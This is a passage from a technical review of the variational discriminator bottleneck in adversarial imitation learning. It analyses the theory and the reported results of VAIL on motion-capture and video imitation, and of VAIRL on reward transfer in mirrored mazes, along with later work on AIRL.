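The discriminator's loss also pushes the encoder towards such a code. With a fixed σ and a limit on every input, the best encoder for classification moves the two groups of codes as far apart as possible. Spreading out the codes within a group only brings some of them closer to the other group. If there is a gap and the encoder is flexible enough, the lowest classification loss therefore comes from putting all expert states at one point and all agent states at the opposite point. Real discriminators may stay well away from this extreme, because they take few steps between policy updates and the agent's behaviour keeps changing. In that case,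 the gradient remains useful because of these features of training, not because of the information limit alone.

### What carries over to a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the values of the reward and never differentiates through the discriminator, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The same bounds still limit those values. Under the theorem's assumptions, p_E and p_A at any mean code differ by a factor of at most exp(2K(exp(2·I_c/K) − 1)). With the humanoid settings, this keeps the reward log(1 + p_E/p_A) between 0.13 and 2.13 for every state.

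The lower end is useful because it rules out the vanishingly small rewards of a saturated discriminator. But the same minimum applies to every state, and a policy needs rewards that differ between states. The limit guarantees no minimum difference, and for long codes it keeps the rewards of any two states within about 4·I_c of each other. A limit of 0.0125 nats would cap the difference at about 0.05, the narrow range that Sohm and colleagues measured in their Klask discriminator.

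Peng and colleagues' systems also depart from the theorem's assumptions. The systems limit the average KL, and the researchers leave extending the proof to that case for future work. In the earlier example of an average limit of 0.5 nats, 5% of the states had codes of 10 nats. If those are agent states that share one code, their reward can be as low as 0.0005. The encoder also outputs a different σ for each input, and the classifier is a single weighted sum, which usually can't represent D* exactly. The image generators learned by maximising log D, so they didn't follow the theorem's gradient either.

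### When the source of every state is certain

The theorem assumes that the limit holds. In practice β has to enforce it, and work on ordinary classifiers suggests that this is hardest when the classes are easy to separate. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) studies the information bottleneck when the input fully determines the label. This is the case for a discriminator when no state could have come from both the expert and the agent, which is also when saturation is a risk.

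A code cannot carry more information about the label than it carries about the input, or more than the label's entropy, which is 0.693 nats for an equal mix of expert and agent. Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that if the input determines the label, the best codes reach whichever limit is lower. The curve of maximum information about the label against information about the input therefore rises with slope 1 until it reaches 0.693 nats, and then it is flat.

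Along the rising line, a code with r nats of information scores r − β·r, or (1 − β)·r, on the standard bottleneck objective. If β is below 1, the score is highest at the top of the line, where the code carries the whole label. If β is above 1, the score is highest at zero. If β is 1, every point on the line has the same score. No value of β singles out an intermediate code, for example one that carries half the label.

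In VAIL's loss, the switch comes at β = 2, the threshold calculated earlier. Kolchinsky and colleagues add that a perfectly flexible code would keep all the information about the label for every β between 0 and 2.

They tested this on MNIST with a hidden layer of two units plus fixed Gaussian noise, training 20 times at each value of the penalty β and keeping the best run. Training produced only three kinds of solution. With no penalty, the layer kept about 8 nats. With a small penalty it kept about 2.3 nats, just enough to identify the digit, and with a larger one it kept nothing. The drop to zero came at β ≈ 0.45 instead of the predicted 1, which they attribute to practical details of the optimisation. So real training may lose all the information at a lower penalty than the theory predicts.

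The result also holds approximately when the labels are almost certain. If the best possible classifier would mislabel 0.05% of an equal mix of two classes, then for β = 0.5 in the standard objective, the bound puts the best code's information about the input within about 0.05 nats of the full 0.693. At an error of 0.5%, the margin is about 0.35 nats, which is too wide to be informative. The all-or-none problem should therefore ease as the agent's behaviour begins to overlap with the expert's.

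Kolchinsky and colleagues raise a second problem, which matters more for the reward. They show that a trivial code, which copies the label with some probability and otherwise sends a fixed symbol, can reach every point on the rising line. Such a code satisfies any limit but carries no information about how one agent state differs from another. The two-point Gaussian code above has the same defect. An information limit controls only how much information a code carries, so a code that carries only label information can satisfy it as well as any other.

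### Holding a limit with a Gaussian code

The Gaussian encoder in a variational discriminator bottleneck can't produce these ideal codes, and its penalty is the KL bound instead of the true mutual information. Both differences round off the corner where the straight line meets the flat part. For the one-number codes with opposite means, we can calculate which β makes a given amount of information optimal. The table compares these values with those for the ideal code when expert and agent are fully separable. The figures for the Gaussian code are not from either paper.

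| β in VAIL's loss | Ideal code (nats) | Gaussian code, KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.8 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 1.99 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| above 2 | 0 | 0 |

Intermediate values of β give intermediate amounts of information, so the all-or-none result no longer holds strictly, but it nearly holds for tight limits. All codes between 0 and 0.35 nats correspond to values of β between 1.8 and 2, and all codes below 0.1 nats fall within the last hundredth. Choosing a fixed β in advance to get a limit of 0.1 nats would therefore be nearly impossible. If the agent matched the expert exactly, the best code would carry no information for any positive β.

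This is a good argument for fixing I_c and letting β adjust itself, but it also suggests that the adjustment could be unstable. If the discriminator trained to its optimum before every change in β, as in the textbook method, a small change in β across 2 could take the code from carrying substantial information to carrying none. Near a tight limit, the amount of information would swing back and forth, and only its average over time would match I_c. VAIL takes a single gradient step between updates of β, which probably damps these swings because the code has no time to reach either extreme.

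Changing the penalty is another way to hold a limit. Kolchinsky and colleagues squared the information term, which penalizes each further nat more than the last and gives every β a single best point on the rising line. On MNIST this gave 10, 6, 3 and 1 clusters of digits as β rose from 0.05 to 2. The clusters had no particular meaning. In one run, eight of the ten digits shared a cluster while 1 and 7 each had their own, and other runs grouped the digits differently.

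Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, proved that any penalty works if it increases with the information and curves upwards. One version aims directly at a chosen amount r*:

```
penalty = β · exp( η · (information − r*) )
```

With a large η, the penalty is negligible below r* and rises very steeply above it, so the result hardly depends on β. Using η = 200, they aimed for 2 bits on MNIST and 16 bits on TREC-6, a question-classification dataset, and got close to both targets over a range of β. This penalty could replace the β update in a discriminator, but they tested it on classifiers with fixed data. A discriminator's data change with every policy update.

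The discriminator, the policy and β may also not settle down together; Peng and colleagues left convergence and stability to future work. In later work on GANs more generally, Chu, Minami and Fukumizu's *Smoothness and Stability in GANs* (2020) derived conditions under which a generator trained by gradient descent eventually stops moving, and used them to explain why gradient penalties and limits on the discriminator's steepness help. *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) analyses how regularisation and the two learning rates affect stability near a solution, for an unconstrained generator and a discriminator that behaves like a very wide neural network. To apply to VAIL, either analysis would have to account for the noisy code, the changing β and a policy that learns from reward values alone.

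## Simulated characters imitating motion capture and video

Limiting a discriminator's information can't guarantee that better attempts earn more reward, so only experiments can show whether it helps a policy. Peng and colleagues first tested VAIL on simulated characters that had to reproduce recorded human movement. On four of the five skills, VAIL's error was about half of GAIL's or less. In a test on video, VAIL was the only one of three methods that learned to run. But much of the improvement over earlier systems came from the discriminator's architecture, and the bottleneck made little difference when characters learned to run from motion capture.

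### The motion-capture tasks

The character was a humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom. It had to learn a backflip, a cartwheel, a dance, a run and a spinning kick, each from a single motion-capture clip of a human actor. Each clip contained about 100 recorded states. Each method was run with three random seeds.

The discriminator received only states as input because the clips contain no actions. Actions such as joint torques are much harder to obtain than joint positions, according to *Humanoid Imitation Learning from Diverse Sources*, a project page from RESL, a robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California.

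Each state contained the positions and velocities of the body parts and a phase variable, which goes from 0 at the start of the motion to 1 at the end. The phase lets the discriminator take timing into account. For example, an upright pose is correct at the start of a backflip but wrong halfway through.

The policy received the state and output a target pose 30 times a second, and a controller at each joint pushed the body towards that pose. VAIL used a code of 128 numbers and an information limit of 0.5 nats for every skill, so its results don't depend on tuning the limit for each skill.

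A backflip is hard to learn by trial and error whatever the reward. *Towards a virtual stuntman*, a Robohub article on an earlier system by some of the same researchers, explains that an agent only receives rewards for states it has visited, and random practice is unlikely to produce a successful flip. The earlier system therefore started each practice attempt at a random point in the clip, which could be in mid-air. Peng and colleagues describe their set-up as similar. If they kept the random starting points, every attempt began in one of the expert's states, where the discriminator cannot distinguish the agent from the expert. That would have made saturation less severe for both GAIL and VAIL.

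### How the test measured error

The test measured the difference between the character's joint rotations and those in the clip, in radians, averaged over an episode of up to 20 seconds. If the character's torso touched the ground, the episode ended and every remaining moment counted as an error of π radians, or 180 degrees.

The score therefore combines falls with inaccurate posture. GAIL's error on the backflip was 0.74 radians. A character that never fell but was off by an average of 42 degrees would get this score. So would one that was counted as fallen a sixth of the time and was off by an average of about 15 degrees the rest of the time. On the harder skills, a lower score may mostly reflect fewer falls rather than more accurate posture.

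### Results on the five skills

Most of the comparisons are with versions of GAIL that use VAIL's discriminator architecture without the bottleneck. One is plain GAIL. Two add instance noise, one to the discriminator's inputs and the other to its last hidden layer, and another adds a gradient penalty. Peng and colleagues also combined VAIL with a gradient penalty.

They compared these with three other systems:

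- Behavioural cloning, which needs actions. They took these from policies that had already learned the skills, and gave it 10,000 examples instead of about 100.
- Their own reimplementation of a GAIL system that Merel and colleagues published in 2017, with a more conventional discriminator.
- DeepMimic, the earlier system in the Robohub article, whose hand-designed reward scores how closely the character follows the clip at each moment.

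The table gives the errors reported in the paper's ICLR version. Lower is better, and the ± figures show the spread across runs. The columns go from GAIL's lowest error to its highest.

| Method | Run | Backflip | Cartwheel | Spinning kick | Dance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 2.63 | 3.01 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.93 |
| Merel's system | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 1.33 ± 0.03 | 1.47 ± 0.12 | 1.82 ± 0.35 | 2.61 ± 0.30 |
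| GAIL | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 0.74 ± 0.15 | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 1.07 ± 0.03 | 1.31 ± 0.16 |
| GAIL, noise on inputs | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.07 | 0.95 ± 0.14 | 0.96 ± 0.08 |
| GAIL, noise on hidden layer | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.12 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.09 | 1.14 ± 0.08 |
| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.80 ± 0.32 |
| VAIL | 0.13 ± 0.01 | 0.36 ± 0.13 | 0.40 ± 0.08 | 0.34 ± 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.21 |
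| VAIL, gradient penalty | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.46 ± 0.17 | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.15 ± 0.01 |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Behavioural cloning failed on every skill. An error of 3.01 is so close to π that, if the character followed the clip at all closely at first, it must have fallen within about a second.

VAIL did better than plain GAIL on all five skills, but not better than the hand-designed reward on the four acrobatic ones. The comparison favors the hand-designed reward, which directly rewards the close tracking that the test measures. VAIL with a gradient penalty still had lower errors than the hand-designed reward on dancing (0.15 against 0.20) and running (0.10 against 0.14). Peng and colleagues write that the hand-designed reward still outperforms the adversarial methods, but this is true of only three skills when this combined method is included.

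### How much of the gain came from the bottleneck

VAIL's error on the backflip was 0.36, against 1.33 for Merel's system. The bottleneck accounts for only part of the difference, because plain GAIL with the new discriminator architecture reached 0.74.

The new architecture is a phase-functioned neural network, which Holden, Komura and Saito introduced in 2017 for character animation. It stores several sets of weights for different points in the motion and blends the sets nearest to the current phase, whereas an ordinary network uses the same weights for every input. In effect, the discriminator has one classifier for take-off and another for landing, with a gradual change between them.

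The next table splits the improvement into two steps, from Merel's system to GAIL and from GAIL to VAIL. The percentages, calculated from the results above, show how much of the remaining error each step removed.

| Skill | New architecture | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.59 (44%) | 0.38 (51%) |
| Cartwheel | 0.63 (43%) | 0.44 (52%) |
| Dance | 1.30 (50%) | 0.91 (69%) |
| Run | 0.35 (67%) | 0.04 (24%) |
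| Spinning kick | 0.75 (41%) | 0.73 (68%) |

The architecture removed more error in radians than the bottleneck on every skill, though only slightly more on the spinning kick. The bottleneck removed a larger share of the remaining error on every skill except running. Neither measure is clearly the right one, and the amount of error attributed to each change could differ if the bottleneck were added first.

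Peng and colleagues also compared three discriminators for VAIL, all with the bottleneck in place: the phase-functioned network, an ordinary network that received the phase as an input, and an ordinary network without the phase. They gave the ordinary networks about as many parameters as the phase-functioned one, so size alone doesn't explain the results. The phase-functioned discriminator did best on every task they compared, and the network without the phase did worst overall. All three did well on running, but the phase-dependent weights were vital for the dance and the backflip.

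The bottleneck did not make up for a poor choice of discriminator. This matters when applying VAIL elsewhere, because many tasks have no natural phase. Tidying a room, for example, can be done in almost any order, while a running cycle or a backflip has a fixed order of poses.

### Comparison with noise and gradient penalties

Plain GAIL is also a weak baseline, since other remedies for saturation already existed. The gradient penalty was the strongest of these overall. On the backflip, the cartwheel and the spinning kick, VAIL's errors were still about 40% to 50% lower than the gradient penalty's, and the ± ranges don't overlap. On the dance, VAIL's average error was half as large, at 0.40 against 0.80, but the ranges overlap and each method had only three runs.

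For running, the error was 0.13 with VAIL, 0.12 with the gradient penalty, and 0.14 with hidden-layer noise. The difference between VAIL and the gradient penalty is about half a degree, well within the spread. Any of these methods therefore seems good enough for that skill.

Adding noise to the inputs gave mixed results. It cut the backflip error from 0.74 to 0.42, and VAIL's error of 0.36 varied too much to be a clear improvement over 0.42. But on the cartwheel and the run, the average error with noise was higher than plain GAIL's. This fits the earlier argument that a fixed amount of noise works at some distances between expert and agent but not at others, although the table alone can't confirm that explanation.

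An early version of the paper gives an error of 0.46 ± 0.04 for hidden-layer noise on the spinning kick, while the ICLR version gives 0.64 ± 0.09. VAIL's error is lower than both, but its advantage is much smaller with the early figure.

Adding a gradient penalty to VAIL lowered the average error on four skills. The error fell most on the dance, from 0.40 to 0.15, and its spread fell from 0.21 to 0.01. The error on the backflip rose from 0.36 to 0.46, but both figures vary so much between runs that the increase may be due to chance. The benefit of using both the bottleneck and the penalty is greater than one would expect if they did the same job.

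### Discriminator accuracy during training

The errors don't show whether VAIL worked by preventing saturation, so Peng and colleagues plotted the discriminator's accuracy during training on the dance.

GAIL's discriminator quickly learned to distinguish the clip from the agent almost perfectly, even with noise added to its inputs. Without the information penalty, VAIL's discriminator still uses a noisy code, but training no longer discourages it from reducing the noise. This version took longer but also reached near-perfect accuracy. With the penalty, accuracy settled at about 80%.

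The run without the penalty is the most useful comparison. It has the same encoder and random draws as VAIL, so the difference must come from the penalty. Random draws alone slowed the discriminator but did not stop it.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret because Peng and colleagues do not say whether they measured accuracy on sampled codes or on the encoder's means. Sampled codes are subject to the accuracy ceiling calculated earlier. At 0.5 nats, the simplest Gaussian code could reach 84% and the best one about 90%, so 80% on sampled codes would be close to the limit. With the simplest code at 80% accuracy, the reward would be about 0.22 at the agent's mean and 1.63 at the expert's, far from the near-zero rewards of a saturated discriminator.

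The ceiling does not apply to the means, which determine the policy's reward. If the 80% was measured using the means, it is more informative about the reward, because the discriminator then misclassified a fifth of the states even without noise.

A discriminator's accuracy also depends on the policy it is trained against. VAIL's policy ended up much closer to the dance clip than GAIL's, with an error of 0.40 against 1.31, so its states were probably harder to tell from the expert's. Better imitation may therefore have caused some of the drop in accuracy, rather than resulted from it. One could test this by freezing a single policy and training both discriminators against it, much as Arjovsky and Bottou did with their image generator.

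The two-point code described earlier would also pass the accuracy test, so an even more direct check would be to measure how much the reward differs between the agent's attempts. VAIL's policies learned the skills, which suggests that training did not produce such a code, at least not early on.

### Fixed and adaptive penalty weights

Peng and colleagues compared several fixed values of the penalty weight β with the automatic update, set to a limit of 0.5 nats. They do not name the skill used, so it is unclear how far the result applies to other skills.

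When the fixed β was too small, the policy did no better than with GAIL. Large values sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy. Updating β automatically worked best.

This is probably because the policy needs a more precise reward as it improves. At first its movements are far from the clip, and even a coarse measure of distance is enough to guide it. Later it has to correct small differences in posture and timing, which a heavily compressed code may no longer distinguish. The automatic update can relax the penalty when the code carries less information than the limit allows, while a large fixed β keeps compressing the code throughout training.

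The plots show that the update kept the average KL close to 0.5 nats in these experiments, even though theory predicts instability for ideal codes. But 0.5 nats is a fairly loose limit, and the theory predicts more instability at much tighter ones.

### Learning to run from rendered video

With motion capture, the discriminator receives a short list of numbers that already describe the body. In the video test, it received colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, each containing 12,288 numbers, most of which carry little information about how the character moves.

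Peng and colleagues used a simpler two-dimensional character with 12 degrees of freedom, because a single camera makes it hard to tell how far away a limb is. They rendered a recorded running motion as a video and gave the frames to the agent as its demonstration. They withheld the original motion from the agent and used it only to measure performance. The agent's state and actions were similar to the humanoid's, so the policy didn't have to learn to interpret images. The difficulty was getting a useful reward from the video frames.

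They compared VAIL with GAIL and with a simple reward based on pixel differences:

```
r = 1 − (sum of squared pixel differences) / (3 · 64²)
```

Here the sum runs over all three colour channels of the agent's frame and the matching video frame. Only VAIL learned to run.

An invented example shows why the pixel reward is a poor guide. Suppose the character is black on a white background, and one leg covers 40 pixels. If the leg just misses its correct position, with no overlap, 80 pixels are wrong and the reward is about 0.980. The reward is the same if the leg is much further away, so the agent can't tell when it is getting closer. If the agent hides the leg behind the other one, only 40 pixels are wrong and the reward rises to 0.990.

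A discriminator can learn features that avoid this problem, but GAIL's discriminator evidently didn't give the policy a usable reward. The demonstration was a single video, and with thousands of pixels to choose from, a flexible classifier can easily find some combination that separates the video's frames from the agent's.

This is VAIL's most striking result, because the other methods failed outright. But it covers one skill and one simplified character, and the comparison did not include GAIL with noise or a gradient penalty. The test therefore shows that plain GAIL was not enough, but not that an information limit was the only possible fix.

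### What the saliency maps show

Peng and colleagues made saliency maps for frames from both the video and the simulation to see which parts of the image the discriminators relied on. A saliency map shows, for each pixel, how much the discriminator's output would change if that pixel changed slightly.

VAIL's maps highlighted connected patches around the character, while GAIL's had less structure. VAIL's gradients also tended to be much larger, which Peng and colleagues take as a possible sign that the bottleneck reduces the vanishing-gradient problem.

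The size of the gradients and their pattern need separate explanations. If t is the discriminator's log-odds, the chain rule gives

```
change in D per pixel = D · (1 − D) · (change in t per pixel)
```

The factor D(1 − D) is the same for every pixel in an image, so saturation can make the whole map fainter but can't change which pixels stand out. The factor is about 0.11 when D is 0.12 and about 0.0001 when D is 0.0001, which makes the map about a thousand times fainter. The scattered pattern in GAIL's maps must therefore come from the features the network learned, perhaps because it relied on small details of individual frames.

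A patch around the character in the maps is a good sign, since the relevant information is there, but it doesn't show how the discriminator uses that information. A discriminator that responds to leg position and one that responds only to the outline of the head could both produce a patch on the body. The maps also describe the effect of very small changes to single pixels, while a different stride changes many pixels at once by a large amount.

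Larger gradients also don't help a policy in themselves, because it learns only from reward values. A better test would be to render a series of gaits, from stumbling to a good run, and check whether the reward rises as the gait improves. Changing only the background would show whether the discriminator was using something irrelevant.

### From synthetic scenes to real footage

Peng and colleagues say that their video results came mainly from synthetic scenes and leave real footage to future work. In the running test, both the demonstration and the agent's attempts were computer renderings. A video of a real person would differ from a rendering of the character in clothing, lighting, background and body shape. The discriminator could use any of these differences to identify the source of a frame, and an information bottleneck alone does not make it rely on movement instead.

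In *SFV*, an overlapping group of researchers (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) used video clips of real people to teach simulated characters acrobatic skills, including a cartwheel on uneven ground and a backflip adapted to a simulated Atlas robot. Their system first reconstructs the person's movement from the video and then rewards the character for following it. No discriminator has to compare a real person with a rendered character, so the success of *SFV* is not evidence that VAIL would work on the same clips.

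## Learning a maze reward that still works when the maze is mirrored

In the motion-capture and video tests, each discriminator only had to train the policy that learned alongside it. A learned reward would be more useful if it could also train a new policy in a changed environment. GAIL's discriminator is poorly suited to this because its reward becomes constant once the policy matches the expert.

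*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, which changes the discriminator so that a reusable reward can be extracted from it. Peng and colleagues added an information bottleneck to AIRL and tested the resulting method, VAIRL, by mirroring a maze after learning the reward. Only the bottleneck and a gradient penalty together matched the expert on the harder of two mazes, but a gradient penalty alone did as well on the easier one.

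### The reward inside AIRL's discriminator

AIRL builds the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

```
D = 1 / ( 1 + π(a|s) · exp(−f(s, a, s′)) )
```

Here s′ is the next state and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to action a. The policy supplies π(a|s), so the discriminator has to learn only f. The policy's reward is

```
r = log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a, s′) − log π(a|s)
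```

When the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. But D is 0.5 only when f equals log π_E(a|s), the log of the expert's action probability, so f still describes the expert even when D is constant.

That description is tied to the training environment. It says which actions the expert prefers there, but not what the expert is trying to reach. Fu and colleagues therefore split f in two:

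```
f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)
```

The reward term g is the part to keep. The shaping term, γ·h(s′) − h(s), absorbs whatever depends on the route. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so the shaping term's contributions along any route add up to roughly h at the end minus h at the start. Adding a shaping term to a reward never changes the best policy, so demonstrations alone can't reveal whether a learned reward contains one.

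Shaping does harm when it is mixed into a reward for actions. Suppose the expert turns left at a junction to get around a wall, and the learned reward gives 1 for pressing left there. In the mirrored maze, the way left is blocked, so an agent that keeps pressing left stays where it is and receives 1 at every step. A reward that depends only on position can't reward the action of pressing left in this way.

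### When AIRL recovers the true reward

Fu and colleagues show that g equals the expert's true reward plus a constant under these conditions:

- Training reaches its optimum.
- The environment is deterministic.
- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does g.
- The environment is "decomposable". Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect all states.

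An environment with two groups of states, where every step switches group, shows why the links matter. A shaping term could raise the reward in one group and lower it in the other without changing the expert's behaviour. The error would show in the agent's behaviour if a new environment let it stay in one group.

The unknown constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but not if the agent can end them early. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* when they trained simulated drivers with AIRL. The rewards were negative on average, so the vehicles immediately drove off the track to end the episode. Adding 5 to every reward solved the problem.

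In Fu and colleagues' tests, a state-only reward transferred much better than the alternatives, though not perfectly. They learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. On the altered ant, a new policy trained on the learned reward scored 130.3, one trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and GAIL's original policy scored −58.8.

Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. On Half-Cheetah, an imitation task with no transfer, AIRL scored 1,840 when its reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could depend only on states.

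### Where VAIRL puts its two encoders

VAIRL gives g and h an encoder each. The first turns the current state into a noisy code z_g. The second produces z_h from the current state and z_h′ from the next one:

```
f = g(z_g) + γ·h(z_h′) − h(z_h)
```

The information limit I_c applies to the three codes together, and β adjusts itself as in VAIL.

The action probability π(a|s) does not pass through either encoder, so the information limit constrains the discriminator's accuracy less. If the codes carried no information, f would be a constant c, and the discriminator's log-odds would be c − log π(a|s). An action that the policy takes 90% of the time would get c + 0.1, and one that it takes 10% of the time would get c + 2.3. The discriminator could therefore still identify the expert whenever the expert did something the policy rarely does, so the accuracy ceiling calculated for VAIL doesn't apply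 to VAIRL. The limit does restrict how finely g and h can vary between positions.

### The two mazes

The C-maze comes from Fu and colleagues and has one internal wall. The S-maze is larger and has two. In both, the agent starts near the bottom and has to reach a fixed target at the top. It controls its acceleration in two dimensions and observes its position but not its velocity. The true reward at each step is

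```
r = −(distance to the goal) − 0.001 · (size of the action)²
```

This setting bends the recovery conditions slightly, because the reward includes a small cost for actions and the agent can't observe its full state.

Peng and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward and saved 535 of its trajectories, far more data than the single clips in the motion tests. Each method learned a reward from these trajectories in the original maze. They then trained a new policy on that reward in a left-right mirror image of the maze. They set I_c to 0.5 nats and the gradient penalty weight to 0.1 for the C-maze, and used 0.05 nats and 0.01 for the S-maze.

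The table gives the mean return, with the standard deviation over five runs. The return is the sum of true rewards over a 100-step episode, so higher is better.

| Method | C-maze | S-maze |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |
| VAIRL, gradient penalty | −9.18 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| VAIRL | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| VAIRL without the KL term | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| AIRL, gradient penalty | −9.14 ± 0.4 | −0.14 ± 0.3 |
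| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| VAIL | −65.6 ± 18.9 | 20.8 ± 39.7 |
| GAIL | −24.6 ± 7.2 | 1.0 ± 1.3 |

### The C-maze needs only one remedy

On the C-maze, the bottleneck raised AIRL's return from −15.3 to −10.0, but a gradient penalty alone reached −9.14. Adding the bottleneck to the penalty gave −9.18, which was no improvement. None of the methods matched the expert. Ignoring the small action cost, a return of −9.14 means the agent was on average about 0.09 units from the goal, compared with 0.05 for the expert.

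The KL term clearly mattered here. Without it, VAIRL scored −25.5, worse than plain AIRL, so the encoder's random sampling did not help by itself.

VAIL did far worse than GAIL in this maze, scoring −65.6 against GAIL's −24.6. Limiting a discriminator's information does not make its output reusable as a reward. That requires separating g from h, and the bottleneck can at best improve the resulting g.

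### The S-maze needs both

The S-maze returns are hard to interpret in absolute terms because the stated reward can never be positive, yet the expert's return is 153.2. Peng and colleagues must have used a different reward in this maze, perhaps with a bonus for reaching the goal, but they give no other formula. A score of 74 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent got about halfway to the goal.

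AIRL scored close to zero with or without a gradient penalty. Peng and colleagues report that its training was too unstable to produce a meaningful reward, so the S-maze result is little evidence about whether a well-learned AIRL reward would transfer.

Most of VAIRL's improvement came from the noisy encoder alone, which raised the return from about zero to 62.3. Adding the KL term, which limits information, raised it to 74.0. With five runs each, the standard error of that second increase is about 23, twice the increase itself. Peng and colleagues note that the return drops on both mazes without the KL term, and argue that noise therefore can't explain all of the gain. The C-maze results support this argument well, but the S-maze results hardly support it.

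Combining the bottleneck with a gradient penalty gave the clearest result. The combination scored 156.5, level with the expert, and the standard deviation fell from 38.7 to 5.6. Neither method came close alone. However, the experiments lack a control that uses a noisy encoder and a gradient penalty without the KL term. That version might have done nearly as well, since the noisy encoder gave most of the earlier gain.

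### Why a smoother reward should transfer

The expert went round one side of the wall, but a new policy in the mirrored maze has to go round the other. In the discriminator's training data, any examples from that other side came from the agent, so a flexible g can fit the data by giving high rewards along the expert's path and low ones elsewhere. That reward trains a good policy in the original maze but discourages the correct route in the mirrored one.

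A smooth g can't follow the corridor so closely. If it rises gradually towards the top of the maze, it gives useful guidance on both sides of the wall. Peng and colleagues' plots of the learned rewards are consistent with this. VAIRL's rewards were generally smoother than AIRL's and closer to the true reward, and with a gradient penalty the S-maze reward rose steadily towards the goal.

The bottleneck smooths g by making positions hard to tell apart. At a limit as tight as 0.05 nats, the noisy codes for most positions overlap heavily, so g can't change sharply from one ordinary position to the next.

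Peng and colleagues applied the gradient penalty only to the expert's data, because penalising the agent's data too made performance worse. The penalty therefore flattens the discriminator around the expert's route, while the information limit covers states from both the expert and the agent. This difference could be why the two work well together, although the experiments don't test it.

A smooth reward can still be wrong. If the expert always passes on the left, a reward that rises smoothly towards the left also fits its behaviour, but it would lead the new agent into the blocked side. Smoothing also removes detail the task needs. If the floor has a narrow hole, for example, the true reward should drop sharply at the edge, and a reward that blurs the edge could let a new policy cut across the corner of the hole. A smooth reward suits the mazes because distance to the goal also changes smoothly.

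### Later tests of AIRL's transfer claim

A learned reward can fail even when the maze stays the same. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) reports an independent test with nine seeds in a similar point-mass maze. The policy that AIRL trained alongside its state-only reward scored −5.43. Policies trained from scratch on the finished reward scored −27.3 in the original maze and −22.7 in the altered one.

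Changing the maze therefore can't explain the failure. A more likely reason is that the first policy learned from a long series of changing rewards, while the new one learned only from the last reward. Peng and colleagues do not report results for new policies trained in the original mazes, so we can't tell from their table whether the reward transfers poorly or can't train a new policy in any maze.

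Transfer also depends on the reinforcement-learning algorithm. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) responded to several studies that found poor transfer. They compared PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and adds a bonus for varied actions, on three pairs of mazes and two pairs of ants. In all five pairs, learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. Some of the reported failures may therefore come from the choice of algorithm. Peng and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation both to learn the reward and to train the new policy, so a better algorithm for training the new policy might have raised some of their scores.

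The theory is less settled than the experiments. Zhang and colleagues replace the decomposability condition with one on P, the matrix of the expert's transition probabilities between states. They require the rank of P − I, where I is the identity matrix, to be one less than the number of states. Their counterexample to the old condition has three states, and the middle one can lead to either of two dead ends. All three states are linked, but the rank of P − I is too low.

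The new condition isn't sufficient either. Suppose an environment has two states and moves the expert to each with equal probability, whatever action the expert takes. The rank condition holds, but the expert's behaviour contains no information about which state it prefers, so no method could recover the reward. The derivation is flawed because it assumes that the difference between the learned and true rewards is zero, when that difference is what it should derive. The environment is also decomposable, so the example shows why Fu and colleagues' restriction to deterministic environments matters.

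In a follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) prove that large random environments almost always meet the rank condition. They conclude that variance in the reinforcement-learning algorithm, rather than AIRL itself, limits transfer. The two-state example undercuts that conclusion. Their basic model also lets every state lead directly to every other, whereas an agent in a maze can only move to nearby positions.

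Random transitions cause a further problem, because AIRL's shaping term uses only the next state that happened to occur. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, replace h(s′) with its average under a learned model of the environment. They report better results than existing methods on simulated locomotion with random transitions, and competitive results when transitions are not random. An information limit would not fix this problem, because it does not average over the possible next states.

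### AIRL in driving

Driving researchers have used AIRL without the bottleneck. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) noted in *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving via Augmented Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that AIRL had been demonstrated only in simple, static environments. They applied it to lane changes among other vehicles, adding hand-designed "semantic" rewards to stabilise training. Their simulated driver performed about as well as the experts on four measures.

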